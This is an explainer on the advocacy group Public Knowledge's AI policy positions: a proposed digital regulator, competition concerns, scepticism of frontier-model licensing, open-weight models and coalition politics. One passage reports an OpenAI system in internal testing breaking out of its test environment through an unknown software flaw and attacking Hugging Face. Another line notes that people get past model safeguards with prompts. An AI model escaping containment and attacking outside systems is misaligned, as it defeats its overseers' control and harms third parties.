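# Public Knowledge's place among consumer advocates in the AI safety debate

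## What is Public Knowledge, and what does it want done about AI?

Public Knowledge is a non-profit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that works on technology policy for consumers. David Bollier, Gigi Sohn and Laurie Racine founded it in 2001. Its stated mission is to promote free expression, an open internet, and access to affordable communications tools and creative works. "Trustworthy AI" is one of eight issues listed on its website, alongside older concerns such as broadband, copyright reform and net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike). It still works on the older issues. One of its tax filings lists copyright among its three largest programmes, with $942,240 in spending, and Krishnan (2026), in *Public Knowledge Expands Broadband Team*, reported new broadband hires in October 2026.

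Public Knowledge is a small organisation, with revenue of $2.88 million in 2024 against expenses of $3.65 million, according to tax data published by ProPublica. Most of its money comes from charitable foundations, including a Ford Foundation grant of $900,000 for April 2025 to March 2027, but it also takes money from companies it wants the government to regulate. Its 2024 donor list shows that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each gave at least $100,000. Public Knowledge accepts no more than 10 percent of its annual budget from any single company, and it says that some donors disagree with its positions. The cap applies to each company separately, however, and these four together gave at least $400,000, about a seventh of that year's revenue. Even so, much of the programme described below, such as limits on acquisitions, is unlikely to be what those donors want.

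Chris Lewis has been Public Knowledge's president and chief executive since 2019. According to his Tech Policy Press profile, he earlier worked in the legislative office of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting. Harold Feld, a senior vice president, and Lisa Macpherson, the policy director, wrote the organisation's main design for a new regulator. Nicholas Garcia, senior policy counsel as of March 2025, wrote its advice on AI to the Trump administration.

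### The terms of the debate

Public Knowledge brought a harm-focused approach to AI. It judges policy by the injuries people suffer or can foreseeably suffer, such as fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy and monopoly. Other consumer groups do the same. The Consumer Federation of America's proposal, *Kitchen Table AI Policy*, addresses the damage AI companies are doing now, and its headings include privacy, fairness and affordability.

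Another part of the field starts from existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. This worry has spread well beyond specialists. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes neighbours in suburban New Jersey asking their congresswoman about self-improving machines taking over the world. Barrett thinks technology executives' apocalyptic talk is a misdirection tactic. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, short of extinction, and bills define it by the number of casualties and the dollar amount of damage.

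A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often define it by the amount of computation used to train it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that an overly broad definition imposes needless rules on fairly harmless models, and that the frontier keeps moving. Frontier-model licensing would require developers to get government permission to train or release such models. Copyright licences, discussed below, are a separate matter. A lighter measure is independent verification, in which a government-approved outside body checks a developer's safety practices.

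In a 2024 federal filing, Public Knowledge argued for openness in AI models. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Disputes over open models are often about marginal risk, the risk these models add beyond that of closed models and existing tools.

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. When Congress preempts state laws, it usually replaces them with a federal rule, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge applies much the same standard to the White House. In *Preemption Isn’t Governance. We Need a Federal Framework for AI*, Purser (2026) criticised an executive order against state AI laws for prioritising industry's complaints about a patchwork of rules.

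### From an expert office to a regulator

The organisation's case for a federal AI body goes back to 2018, four years before ChatGPT, when Ryan Clough, then its general counsel, wrote *The Inevitability of AI Law & Policy*. In remarks that Public Knowledge released with the paper, he started from the argument that although AI can misjudge anyone, the record showed that it more often mistreats less powerful people, who also have less recourse.

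What he wanted was modest by later standards. Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines* (2018) stressed that Clough was proposing neither an overarching regulator nor sweeping rule-making power. The new authority would help existing regulators with problems that recur across industries. A banking regulator and a health regulator, say, may both need to know whether an opaque algorithm discriminates, and Clough saw little sense in each of them working it out alone. The authority would also do four other jobs:

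- protect public values when agencies buy AI systems, and keep them from getting locked in with one vendor
- draw AI practitioners into the civil service
- find gaps in the law, such as who is liable when an autonomous system does damage
- coordinate American positions on AI abroad

Creating it would take an act of Congress, though a president could do parts of the job by executive order.

Meanwhile, Feld was developing a much more forceful proposal for regulating online platforms. His 2019 book, *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, called for continuous federal oversight of them and offered a new measure of market dominance, the "cost of exclusion", which is roughly how much a person or business loses by being shut out of a platform. According to *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026), he wanted the overseer to be able to make platforms let users take their data elsewhere,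 make dominant platforms let rival services connect to them, and limit a platform's size and its expansion into neighbouring businesses, with break-ups as a last resort.

The two lines of work have since merged into one proposal for a "digital regulator", an expert federal agency for digital platforms and AI. Public Knowledge's one-page summary, *Digital Regulator Proposal* (2024), gives the agency power to make binding rules, requires the testing and auditing of algorithms for discrimination and for hidden favouring of a platform's own products, and restricts acquisitions by dominant platforms. Feld and Macpherson's *Building the Digital Platform Commission*, which Public Knowledge released in April 2025, sets out the proposal more fully. It grew out of listening sessions and a workshop with 25 experts. Public Knowledge says the agency would do research, set standards, impose remedies, monitor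 compliance and take companies to court. Lenhart and Ramzanali highlight the emphasis on research, since the agency would both study platforms itself and open data to academics and civil society groups.

The proposed regulator's legal form was harder to settle. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025) gives the fullest account of the debate at the workshop. Some participants favoured a commission with several members, which tends to follow procedure closely, especially when it includes members of the minority party. An agency inside the executive branch might act faster. Others suggested a research body with no enforcement powers. Feld and Macpherson supported an independent commission modelled on the FCC, but they raised two doubts. The Supreme Court had made it harder for Congress to give authority to agencies, notably in its 2024 *Loper Bright*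 decision, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The administration had also just fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law.

The second doubt was well founded. Public Knowledge supported Rebecca Slaughter, one of the fired commissioners, in the Supreme Court, where Bergmayer and Phillips (2025) filed its *Brief of Public Knowledge as Amicus Curiae in Support of Respondents*. In June 2026 the justices ruled 6–3 that her firing was lawful, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), a president can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The FCC was the model for the new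 commission, and one of its members, Anna Gomez, warned in the FCC's *Gomez on SCOTUS Decision on Independent Federal Commissions* (2026) that the decision puts at risk the way Congress meant such bodies to work. Congress could still create a Digital Platform Commission with members from both parties, but it could not promise them much protection from the president, and that protection was a large part of the reason for choosing a commission.

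The FTC would keep its powers under the proposal. In a question-and-answer list that accompanies the one-page summary, also titled *Digital Regulator Proposal* (Public Knowledge, 2024), the organisation asks Congress not to displace any existing agency or state regulator. It argues against simply enlarging the FTC, which it says lacks specific experience with platforms and mostly acts after the fact. It also argues against giving the FCC power over platforms, because the FCC might blur the line between regulating networks and regulating content, and might favour the network companies it has always dealt with. The workshop participants disagreed about whether the new agency should take privacy cases from the FTC. Public Knowledge said in 2024 that the new agency should police privacy on platforms and that a separate federal law should cover everyone else.

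The new agency would oversee generative AI in two ways, because Public Knowledge treats AI "as both a tool and a digital platform". When a bank uses a model to score loan applications, the AI is a tool, and the agency would advise the banking regulators. A public chatbot such as ChatGPT is a platform, so the agency would regulate its safety directly, along with the AI that other platforms use. The agency would also regulate small companies, but with lighter duties on competition. In this context, Public Knowledge names the harms of racial bias, labour exploitation, disinformation, and invasions of privacy and autonomy, but does not mention extinction or mass casualties.

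Public Knowledge's design for a regulator also leaves out any power to approve a model before release. This is a choice, since other designs for a tech regulator include that power. Andrew Tutt's 2016 proposal for an "FDA for Algorithms", which Lenhart and Ramzanali also summarise, would have kept certain algorithms off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. Feld took part in a 2026 meeting on digital regulators. The meeting's research agenda (Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics, 2026) lists licensing before release as a question still to study, and does not commit any participant to a view.

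### Why competition comes first

Much of Public Knowledge's concern about AI is about who owns it. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the leading firms spend billions of dollars on their own data centres. A start-up or university that can't afford this has to rent capacity from a cloud company, which sets the price and terms and may well sell a rival model. Garcia argued in 2025 that cost and the fear of copyright suits also leave competitive training data to "the biggest (or most reckless) companies". The same few firms can then dictate terms to their customers. A government agency that has built its services around one vendor's model finds it expensive to switch and may have no way to inspect how the model reaches decisions.

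Garcia uses broadband as a cautionary tale. Public money paid for the early internet, private companies took over the physical network, and Americans ended up with slow, expensive service and little choice of provider. The comparison fits computing power well, since a new competitor has to spend billions before it has anything to sell. Chatbots are a weaker match because switching between them takes a minute, while switching broadband lines is much harder.

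Garcia (2025) made these arguments in a comment sent on March 15 to the White House science office, which was gathering advice for the administration's AI Action Plan. He asked the office to leave copyright law unchanged, arguing that training on copyrighted works is already lawful and that compulsory licence fees would drive small companies and non-profits out of the field. The AI developers on the donor list have good reason to like that request, though it also follows from the organisation's long-standing opposition to wider copyright. He also asked for tax breaks, grants or public recognition to support open-source AI, and argued that partial openness, such as releasing a model's weights, is valuable even when full openness isn't achievable.

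The most ambitious request was for public investment, or "Public AI". Garcia opposed subsidies for private data centres and wanted the government to build public computing centres at federal agencies, universities and national laboratories, perhaps with smaller ones at schools and libraries. As a first step, he endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill to support the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing and data. He also wanted pilot schemes to open public computing to small businesses and individuals. The Library of Congress could curate public datasets. Government laboratories would train their own models, and could release them openly, to give agencies an alternative to private vendors' products. Garcia did not estimate the cost of these proposals, which is a serious gap given what he says the leading firms spend.

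His last request was that people get an understandable explanation when an AI system influences a decision about their job, loan or health care. Garcia called for voluntary standards, coordinated by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the government's AI Safety Institute, but he also wrote that audits and certifications must be enforceable. He did not say who would enforce them. A month later, Feld and Macpherson assigned enforcement to the new regulator. Garcia may have left the regulator out because he was writing to an administration that talked about AI "dominance".

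### Objections to a new agency

Free-market critics think the agency would have too much power. Senator Michael Bennet's 2022 bill for a Digital Platform Commission, which, according to Public Knowledge, drew on Feld's book, allowed fines of up to 15 percent of a company's global revenue. RealClearPolicy's *Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be Big Mistake* (2022) objected that the commission could regulate virtually every aspect of a platform and would badly hamper innovation. Public Knowledge replies that dominant firms are the obstacle to innovation, and that the agency would go easier on small platforms. The two sides disagree about what holds new companies back, and neither settles the question with evidence about AI.

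A different objection, which critics of the large platforms can also raise, is that a new regulator would overlap with existing agencies. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued in an October 2026 op-ed that existing laws are enough to check the AI giants if the government uses them. She also discussed this argument in an interview with Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026), *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*. Public Knowledge does not dispute that those laws apply, but it argues that they are divided among several agencies, each responsible for a small part of the problem. *Building a Better Big Tech Mouse Trap* presents a single "cop on the beat" as more efficient. That is somewhat at odds with the promise to leave every existing agency's powers in place, because companies would face a new regulator in addition to all the existing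 ones.

Another risk is capture, where an industry comes to steer the agency that oversees it. Kausche and Weiss conclude in *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* that the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law meant to constrain large platforms, instead entrenched them as gatekeepers of the internet. Public Knowledge's safeguard is redundancy, so that the FTC and the states can still act if the new agency becomes lax or abuses its power. This is a decent defence against an agency that does nothing, but it helps less with the problem Kausche and Weiss found, because in their account the platforms quietly shaped the available options while the law was still being developed.

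In principle, Public Knowledge has the stronger argument about delay. Antitrust cases take years and bind only the companies in court, while a rule binds every platform at once. Feld pointed out in 2025 that the federal government had already spent five years suing Google and Meta. But seven years after Feld's book, there is still no digital regulator to write such rules. Bennet's bill to create one failed in 2022 and again after he reintroduced it in 2023. A similar bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham also failed. The FRONTIER Act, the AI bill that Public Knowledge backed in August 2026, was a narrower measure about frontier models.

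## How does it differ from groups focused on existential risk, and why did it doubt frontier licensing?

Public Knowledge changed its position when it backed a bill about frontier models. In 2023 and 2024 it doubted that these models made a sensible legal category, while groups worried about existential risk wanted strict rules for them. Its view is now closer to theirs. Garcia calls for binding rules for frontier models during development, before release and after release, according to a 2026 release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

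The other groups differ considerably among themselves. The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a more moderate Washington group, asked in its 2026 blueprint for federal safety standards, independent assurance that companies meet them, and confidential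 reports to the government on how far AI has automated AI research.

### What they disagree about

In the *Comments of Public Knowledge*, sent to the White House science office in July 2023, Garcia, McPherson and colleagues (2023) accepted a need to reduce existential risk even if it is improbable, but wrote that it "cannot be the only priority". They feared that such extreme stakes would crowd out all other concerns, and suspected that rogue AI got so much attention partly because it is easier to picture than subtler harms. Feld was blunter in a June 2023 post for Public Knowledge. He called the public mood an "uncanny valley freakout", a reaction to machines that seem almost human, and warned that freakouts rarely produce good policy.

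Advocates of frontier rules mostly agree that present harms matter. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the fullest early case for licensing, says governments should urgently address the risks of current systems and add frontier rules to that work. The disagreement over harms is therefore mostly about how likely the worst outcomes are and how Congress should spend its limited time.

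The disagreement about evidence is more fundamental. Public Knowledge wanted clear evidence of a risk before the government restricted a technology with many good uses. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to cover models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because tests may miss them and a release may be impossible to undo. The Future of Life Institute's ban would go further and put the whole burden of proof on developers. But Feld accepted some of the reasoning for acting early. Writing about AI in wireless networks, he pointed out that privacy and security problems are often fairly easy to prevent during design and very hard to fix later.

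ARI and Public Knowledge also differed on whom to regulate. ARI would put binding duties on "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers", while Public Knowledge wanted to spread responsibility much more widely. Garcia (2023), in the *Comments of Public Knowledge* filed that June, proposed holding data providers responsible for bad data, developers for design flaws, deployers for putting a model to an unsuitable use, and users for breaking the law with it. He admitted that it can be hard to tell which of them introduced a problem. This is a serious difficulty with general-purpose models, because one injury may have a cause at every stage.

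The two sides disagree most about open release. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) argued in the March *Comments of Public Knowledge* that it makes AI safer because outsiders can test a model, fix its faults and check whether it complies with civil rights law. Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good, but they would withhold potentially dangerous capabilities, much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the company has a patch. The comparison is imperfect because the wait for a patch has an obvious end, whereas it is much harder to tell when their condition for releasing a model, that safe deployment be "demonstrably feasible", has been met.

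### The licensing debate of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). He was thinking more of future systems than of the models available then. But the proposal lacked detail. In Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski said she was "a little perplexed" by it.

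*Frontier AI Regulation* supplied much of the missing argument. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though the paper did not speak for their employers. It rests on three problems:

- Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and no developer can test for everything. Users keep finding new ones after release, sometimes just by asking a model to reason step by step.
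- Safeguards often fail, because people find prompts that get round them.
- Models spread. Training one cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a copy is cheap. Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the weights online.

Ordinary enforcement punishes a company after it breaks a rule, which may be too late if the model is already on thousands of computers. Under a licensing system, a developer can't release a model until it has shown that the model meets safety standards, as with new drugs. Anderljung and colleagues also considered requiring a licence to *develop* a model, since thieves can steal one before release and companies often use a model internally first. They cited experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens as precedents, where American law regulates the research as well as the product.

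The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" described licensing as appropriate only for the highest-risk activities and said that imposing it on the models of that time might be excessive. It also warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

Licensing had supporters in both parties, and members of both worried about who would benefit. Axios reported in July 2023 that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted licences but not a regime that only major corporations could satisfy. Microsoft supported licences for "highly capable" models. IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle", and Stability AI, which released open models, was hesitant about a requirement that only a handful of firms could meet. Open models looked especially vulnerable because nobody controls them centrally, which makes it unclear who would hold the licence.

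Public Knowledge mostly stayed out of this argument. On the day Altman testified, it wrote to Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led the subcommittee. Its letter, *Submission for the Hearing Record* (2023), called for a new expert authority on AI inside its proposed digital regulator, with power to set and enforce rules, but did not mention licences. Two months later, Garcia, McPherson and colleagues supported the case for an AI regulator by saying that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would warmly welcome one, which was an odd argument for an organisation so worried about incumbents.

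Public Knowledge seems to have made no clear statement for or against frontier-model licensing. Feld came closest in a June 2023 post, where he warned that "licensing regimes" and other rules designed for chatbots would shut all but the largest companies out of specialised work such as medical AI. But he may have meant copyright licensing, since he discussed "content licensing" earlier in the post. In 2024, Public Knowledge openly questioned whether frontier models should be a regulatory class at all, a doubt that applies to licensing as much as to milder frontier rules.

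Licensing has since lost support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists four measures that recur in frontier laws and bills: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Licensing is not among them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation explains that the FRONTIER Act would license the outside bodies that check developers, but not the models themselves. ARI objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model, but acknowledged that the bill gives the government a way to halt deployment.

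### The 2024 doubts, and how they have aged

Public Knowledge sent its March 2024 filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was studying open-weight models for President Biden. Public Knowledge also signed a joint letter to NTIA, but its own filing has the fuller argument.

Garcia and colleagues began by doubting that foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, would last as a regulatory category. In 2024 these models were few, expensive and clearly the best, which made them attractive to regulate. But smaller models were catching up, and more of them could run on consumer hardware. A law written for a few giant models in the cloud might soon fail to cover much of the risk.

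The safety side's best reply is that the law can change which models it covers. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, perhaps 10^26 operations, and refining the definition later. That was probably more than any model had used by then. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, still thinks training computation is a workable proxy, provided that definitions keep changing and focus on capability. The category is at least still used in law. The Center for Data Innovation reports that three American states and the European Union have statutes on the most capable models.

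The technical reason for doubt has held up better. A rule on frontier models mostly gives people time before cheaper models can do the same things. That time can be very valuable if somebody uses it to prepare defenses. Anderljung and colleagues, for instance, wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences.

Public Knowledge also objected to the term "dual-use", which Biden's executive order on AI had applied to models with both dangerous and harmless uses. Garcia and colleagues thought the term suited a specialised tool, such as one that writes security patches and could therefore help write attacks, because its developer knows the danger and can design for it. A general language model, however, may be dangerous simply because it is good at handling language and code. They borrowed the writer Cory Doctorow's argument that nobody can build a computer that runs every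 program except the ones we dislike, and that the nearest thing is a computer with spyware on it. They concluded that, for some misuse, the law should pursue the people responsible rather than the tool.

Anderljung and colleagues accept that these models are general but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if a model can do almost anything, regulators can't predict who will misuse it, and some who do will be criminals or hostile governments beyond the reach of ordinary regulation. The developer is the only party regulators can reliably find.

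Events in 2026 supported the safety side on this point. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls its cyber capabilities unprecedented and credits them with shifting the whole policy debate. General models had become very good at the skill Public Knowledge had used as its example of true dual use. Then an OpenAI system exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Public Citizen (2026), another consumer group, described the incident in a letter to Congress that July. The system was still in internal testing and no malicious customer was involved, so a rule aimed only at users, or only at release, would not have covered it.

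The filing's most influential idea is probably that officials should judge open models by their marginal risk. For example, a model that can fake photographs may change little, because people can already do that with Photoshop. Anderljung and colleagues reason similarly, and would call a capability dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it.

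The dispute is about how to apply the test. A closed model may have the same abilities as an open one, but its developer can monitor users, block them, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall published weights, and later fine-tuning or better tools may bring out abilities that no one measured at release. And if each new open model is compared only with the last one, many small increases in danger can add up to a large risk that no single comparison would reveal.

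This debate matters more now that models are more capable. Openness was easy for Public Knowledge to defend in 2024 when the concern was fake photographs, but it would be much harder to defend for a model with cyber skills like those of Mythos. Many companies still think openness is worth the risk. When the Trump administration considered limits on open-weight models in July 2026, most of the industry objected in a letter organised by Nvidia. OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign at all, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

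Public Knowledge also overstated how much publishing weights improves safety. Garcia and colleagues themselves compared releasing only the weights to giving away compiled software without the source code. They considered information about the training data perhaps the most important part of real openness. By that standard, many open-weight models allow much less scrutiny than the filing's safety argument depends on.

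The last of the four doubts was about competition. Garcia and colleagues argued that heavy or unclear rules hurt small developers most, because large firms can afford lawyers and may profit from the confusion. They wanted duties to vary with a developer's computing power, its size and whether it is commercial. They cited the 1956 antitrust settlement that made the Bell System license 7,820 patents free of charge, which many small, young companies built on. The settlement is decent evidence that access to technology helps newcomers, but weaker evidence about safety rules, since it imposed none.

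ARI's blueprint roughly exempts newcomers, which is the obvious reply to this worry. A small developer training its own model is unlikely to reach the thresholds as long as they stay high, so the worry is weaker for the laws now on offer. The warning about unclear rules remains relevant. In August 2026, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues complained about opaque standards in the administration's formally voluntary reviews of frontier models (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) released a letter warning that officials could limit a model to government-approved users under requirements that are not public. This would be close to licensing, but without the published standards that Anderljung and colleagues wanted first.

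### One small developer, two systems

Suppose a company of five people trains an existing open model further to make a coding assistant and wants to publish the weights. Under the licensing system in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the company could probably publish them the same day because the model would fall below the threshold.

But suppose the model counts as a frontier model because the model it was built on did. The company would then have to test for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine the model, and wait for permission. If the tests found no severe risk, it could publish. If the results were uncertain, Anderljung and colleagues suggest keeping the weights from high-risk parties and monitoring the model for perhaps a year. If the model had some dangerous uses, they suggest measures such as identity checks on users and limits on fine-tuning. The company can't enforce any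 of these conditions on a file that anyone can download, so it probably couldn't release an open model unless the tests found no severe risk.

Public Knowledge's scheme would let the company choose whether to test the coding assistant before release. American courts have generally allowed software developers to disclaim liability in their licence terms, while makers of power tools or toys usually cannot. Garcia and colleagues wanted AI developers to face something closer to the rule for toys, with a safe harbour for open models. If the assistant passed the tests, the company would have met its duty of care and would be treated leniently, much like a developer of ordinary software. If the company released it without testing, it would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms, so an injured person would not have to prove the company was careless.

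Closed models would not get this safe harbour. ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024) reported that the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the Center for Data Innovation wanted NTIA to treat open and closed models alike.

As with a licence, a developer would earn the certificate by meeting a safety standard before release, and would probably have to renew it periodically. Garcia and colleagues compared the process to the rules for both cars and medicines, although American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, while drug companies need government approval before they can sell a new drug. Unlike a licence, the certificate would not be legally required for publication. But investors and insurers might not let a small company take on open-ended liability, which would make certification compulsory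 in practice for anyone who needed their money.

The scheme also has some of the problems Public Knowledge saw in other rules. Testing costs weigh most on small developers, and the filing does not specify who would run the tests or pay for them. A testing backlog would leave the five-person company waiting for its certificate or publishing with full liability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a different proposal, for compulsory government testing before release, in which the testers cannot block a model and the developer may go ahead if the testers miss a deadline. It concluded that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools.

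In 2023 Garcia had written that oversight could not be left to "voluntary certifications". The 2024 scheme is consistent with that only if developers fear strict liability. That threat should work well on a company with money to lose, at least for ordinary injuries, such as a faulty medical tool harming a patient. It would have much less effect on an anonymous hobbyist or a firm with few assets, because neither could pay a large judgment. If the coding assistant helped someone shut down a hospital network, the five-person company would probably go bankrupt long before it compensated the victims, and the weights would still be online.

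## Which groups does it work with, and where do they disagree?

Public Knowledge works with different groups on different issues. It has defended open models alongside free-market think tanks that dislike much of its regulatory programme, and state AI laws alongside unions, civil rights groups and organisations worried about catastrophic risk. The groups most similar to it are probably the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington. But the three don't always act together, and a different pair signed each of three big joint statements on AI, from March 2024, May 2024 and May 2025.

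### The letter on open models

On 25 March 2024, 23 organisations and 24 academics wrote to Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NTIA. Public Knowledge and EFF signed and EPIC did not. The other signatories were a mixed group. They included Mozilla, Creative Commons, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the National Fair Housing Alliance, but also the R Street Institute, ITIF and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. In *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024) they made three requests:

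- Policy should preserve the benefits of open models, such as cheaper research.
- Policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk.
- Officials should prefer targeted remedies, such as enforcing civil rights law, to broad limits on publishing weights.

The signatories were especially worried about export controls on model weights, which they thought might be unconstitutional because courts have treated source code as speech. They also wanted measures of risk that didn't rely only on training computation, and they wanted the agencies in charge of competition and civil rights to have a say alongside those in charge of national security. They conceded that openness sometimes makes AI riskier.

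NTIA's report came out that July. According to Public Knowledge, the agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor their marginal risks without limiting publication. This was close to what the letter asked for, but it's hard to know how much the letter contributed, since NTIA heard from many others, including a civil rights coalition whose comments the ACLU (2024) published. NTIA based its finding on the evidence available in 2024 and wanted the government to keep measuring those risks and be able to respond, so the same reasoning could support limits on a more dangerous model later.

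The coalition agreed much less about what should replace restrictions. Public Knowledge wanted a safe harbour for open models alone, while R Street wanted open and closed models treated equally. The coalition avoided this disagreement in its joint letter by leaving out liability.

### The Shadow Report

Two months later the groups aligned differently. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had held nine closed forums on AI and released a roadmap for legislation. EPIC was one of 13 contributors to a reply, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024), better known as the Shadow Report, and EFF signed it. EPIC (2024) counted 52 other organisations and advocates behind the report, but Public Knowledge neither contributed to it nor signed it.

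Much of the Shadow Report is a complaint about the forums' process. It notes that 41 percent of participants had ties to the technology industry, and it calls engaging with the forums' results "futile". Instead it collects 206 resources under eleven issues on which it calls for enforceable laws, none of which is about catastrophic or existential risk: racial justice, immigration, accountability for AI companies' claims, labour, privacy and surveillance, competition, consumer protection, democracy, industrial policy, poverty, and climate change.

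Public Knowledge published its own response that week. It backed the criticism of the forums, even though it was one of the few civil society groups Schumer had invited, and described all eleven issues as critical areas for policy. It went into most detail on privacy, civil rights and competition. It also called for its proposed digital regulator and added a twelfth issue, openness, in which it includes both open-source AI and the fair use of copyrighted works.

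The two responses to Schumer also differed in tactics. Public Knowledge called his roadmap an important step towards bipartisan consensus and offered to help improve it, whereas the Shadow Report called for starting again from its own list. The same difference recurred in 2026 over a much more consequential bill.

### What each group wants first

EFF is the group closest to Public Knowledge on speech and copyright. In its 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan, EFF opposed copyright licensing schemes for AI training, arguing, much as Garcia did, that only the biggest companies could afford them. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2025) made a similar argument in *California’s A.B. 412* against a state bill that would make developers track and disclose every registered copyrighted work they train on. Both organisations also oppose the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on AI replicas of people's voices and likenesses.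 EFF objects that the bill's takedown system would encourage automated censorship, and Public Knowledge joined a letter about the harm to free expression (*Letter to Senate Judiciary on NO FAKES Act*, Public Knowledge, 2025).

Public Knowledge and EFF are further apart on regulation. EFF wants lawmakers to keep to "tested solutions addressing actual harms", and in 2025 it complained about sweeping proposals based on speculation. A new agency with broad power to write rules is hard to reconcile with that position. The binding rules for frontier models during development that Garcia called for in 2026 are even harder to reconcile with it, because they are meant to prevent harms that mostly haven't happened yet.

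EPIC concentrates on personal data and the right to sue. With the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, it wrote a model bill on chatbots. The bill limits companies' use of people's conversations for training, advertising and profiling, and sets out when people can sue a chatbot company over an injury. EPIC reported that a New Jersey Assembly committee advanced a version in October 2026. The bill may be compatible with Public Knowledge's safe harbour for open models, since an injured user could sue the company that runs a chatbot while the developer of the underlying open model kept its protection. The two would conflict if the same company developed the model and ran the chatbot, or if the company running the chatbot had no money to pay damages.

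Public Citizen and the CFA base their arguments on harm to consumers and the states' power to address it. In House testimony for Public Citizen, Branch (2025) listed automated discrimination, workplace surveillance and large-scale fraud among the harms AI already causes, and opposed giving developers broad immunity. The CFA wants Congress to pass separate bills on privacy, AI scams, dangerous chatbots, data centres and surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set the price each customer sees.

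The CFA wants Congress to write rules for particular injuries, while Public Knowledge wants it to create an agency that would write many of the rules. Public Knowledge's approach should adapt better over time, since an agency can update a rule without waiting for a new statute. But an agency takes years to set up, and Congress has repeatedly declined to create this one. The CFA and EPIC at least have a bill moving through a state legislature, though it has only reached a committee vote and is still far from becoming law.

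### The fight over preemption

Repeated attempts to override state AI laws brought these groups together with people worried about catastrophic risk. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, as part of a budget package. About 140 organisations objected in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter organised by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress. Public Knowledge, EPIC, the CFA and Public Citizen signed it, but EFF did not. ARI and Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, also signed.

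The groups allied because the ban covered almost every kind of state AI law. A group that wanted states to act on deepfakes had to defeat the same clause as one that wanted them to act on biological weapons. The letter listed dangers ranging from rent-setting algorithms to attacks on critical infrastructure, and its signatories admitted that they would disagree about other parts of the package. The alliance extended beyond the letter, and Public Citizen also credited Republicans, social conservatives and medical professionals with the ban's defeat.

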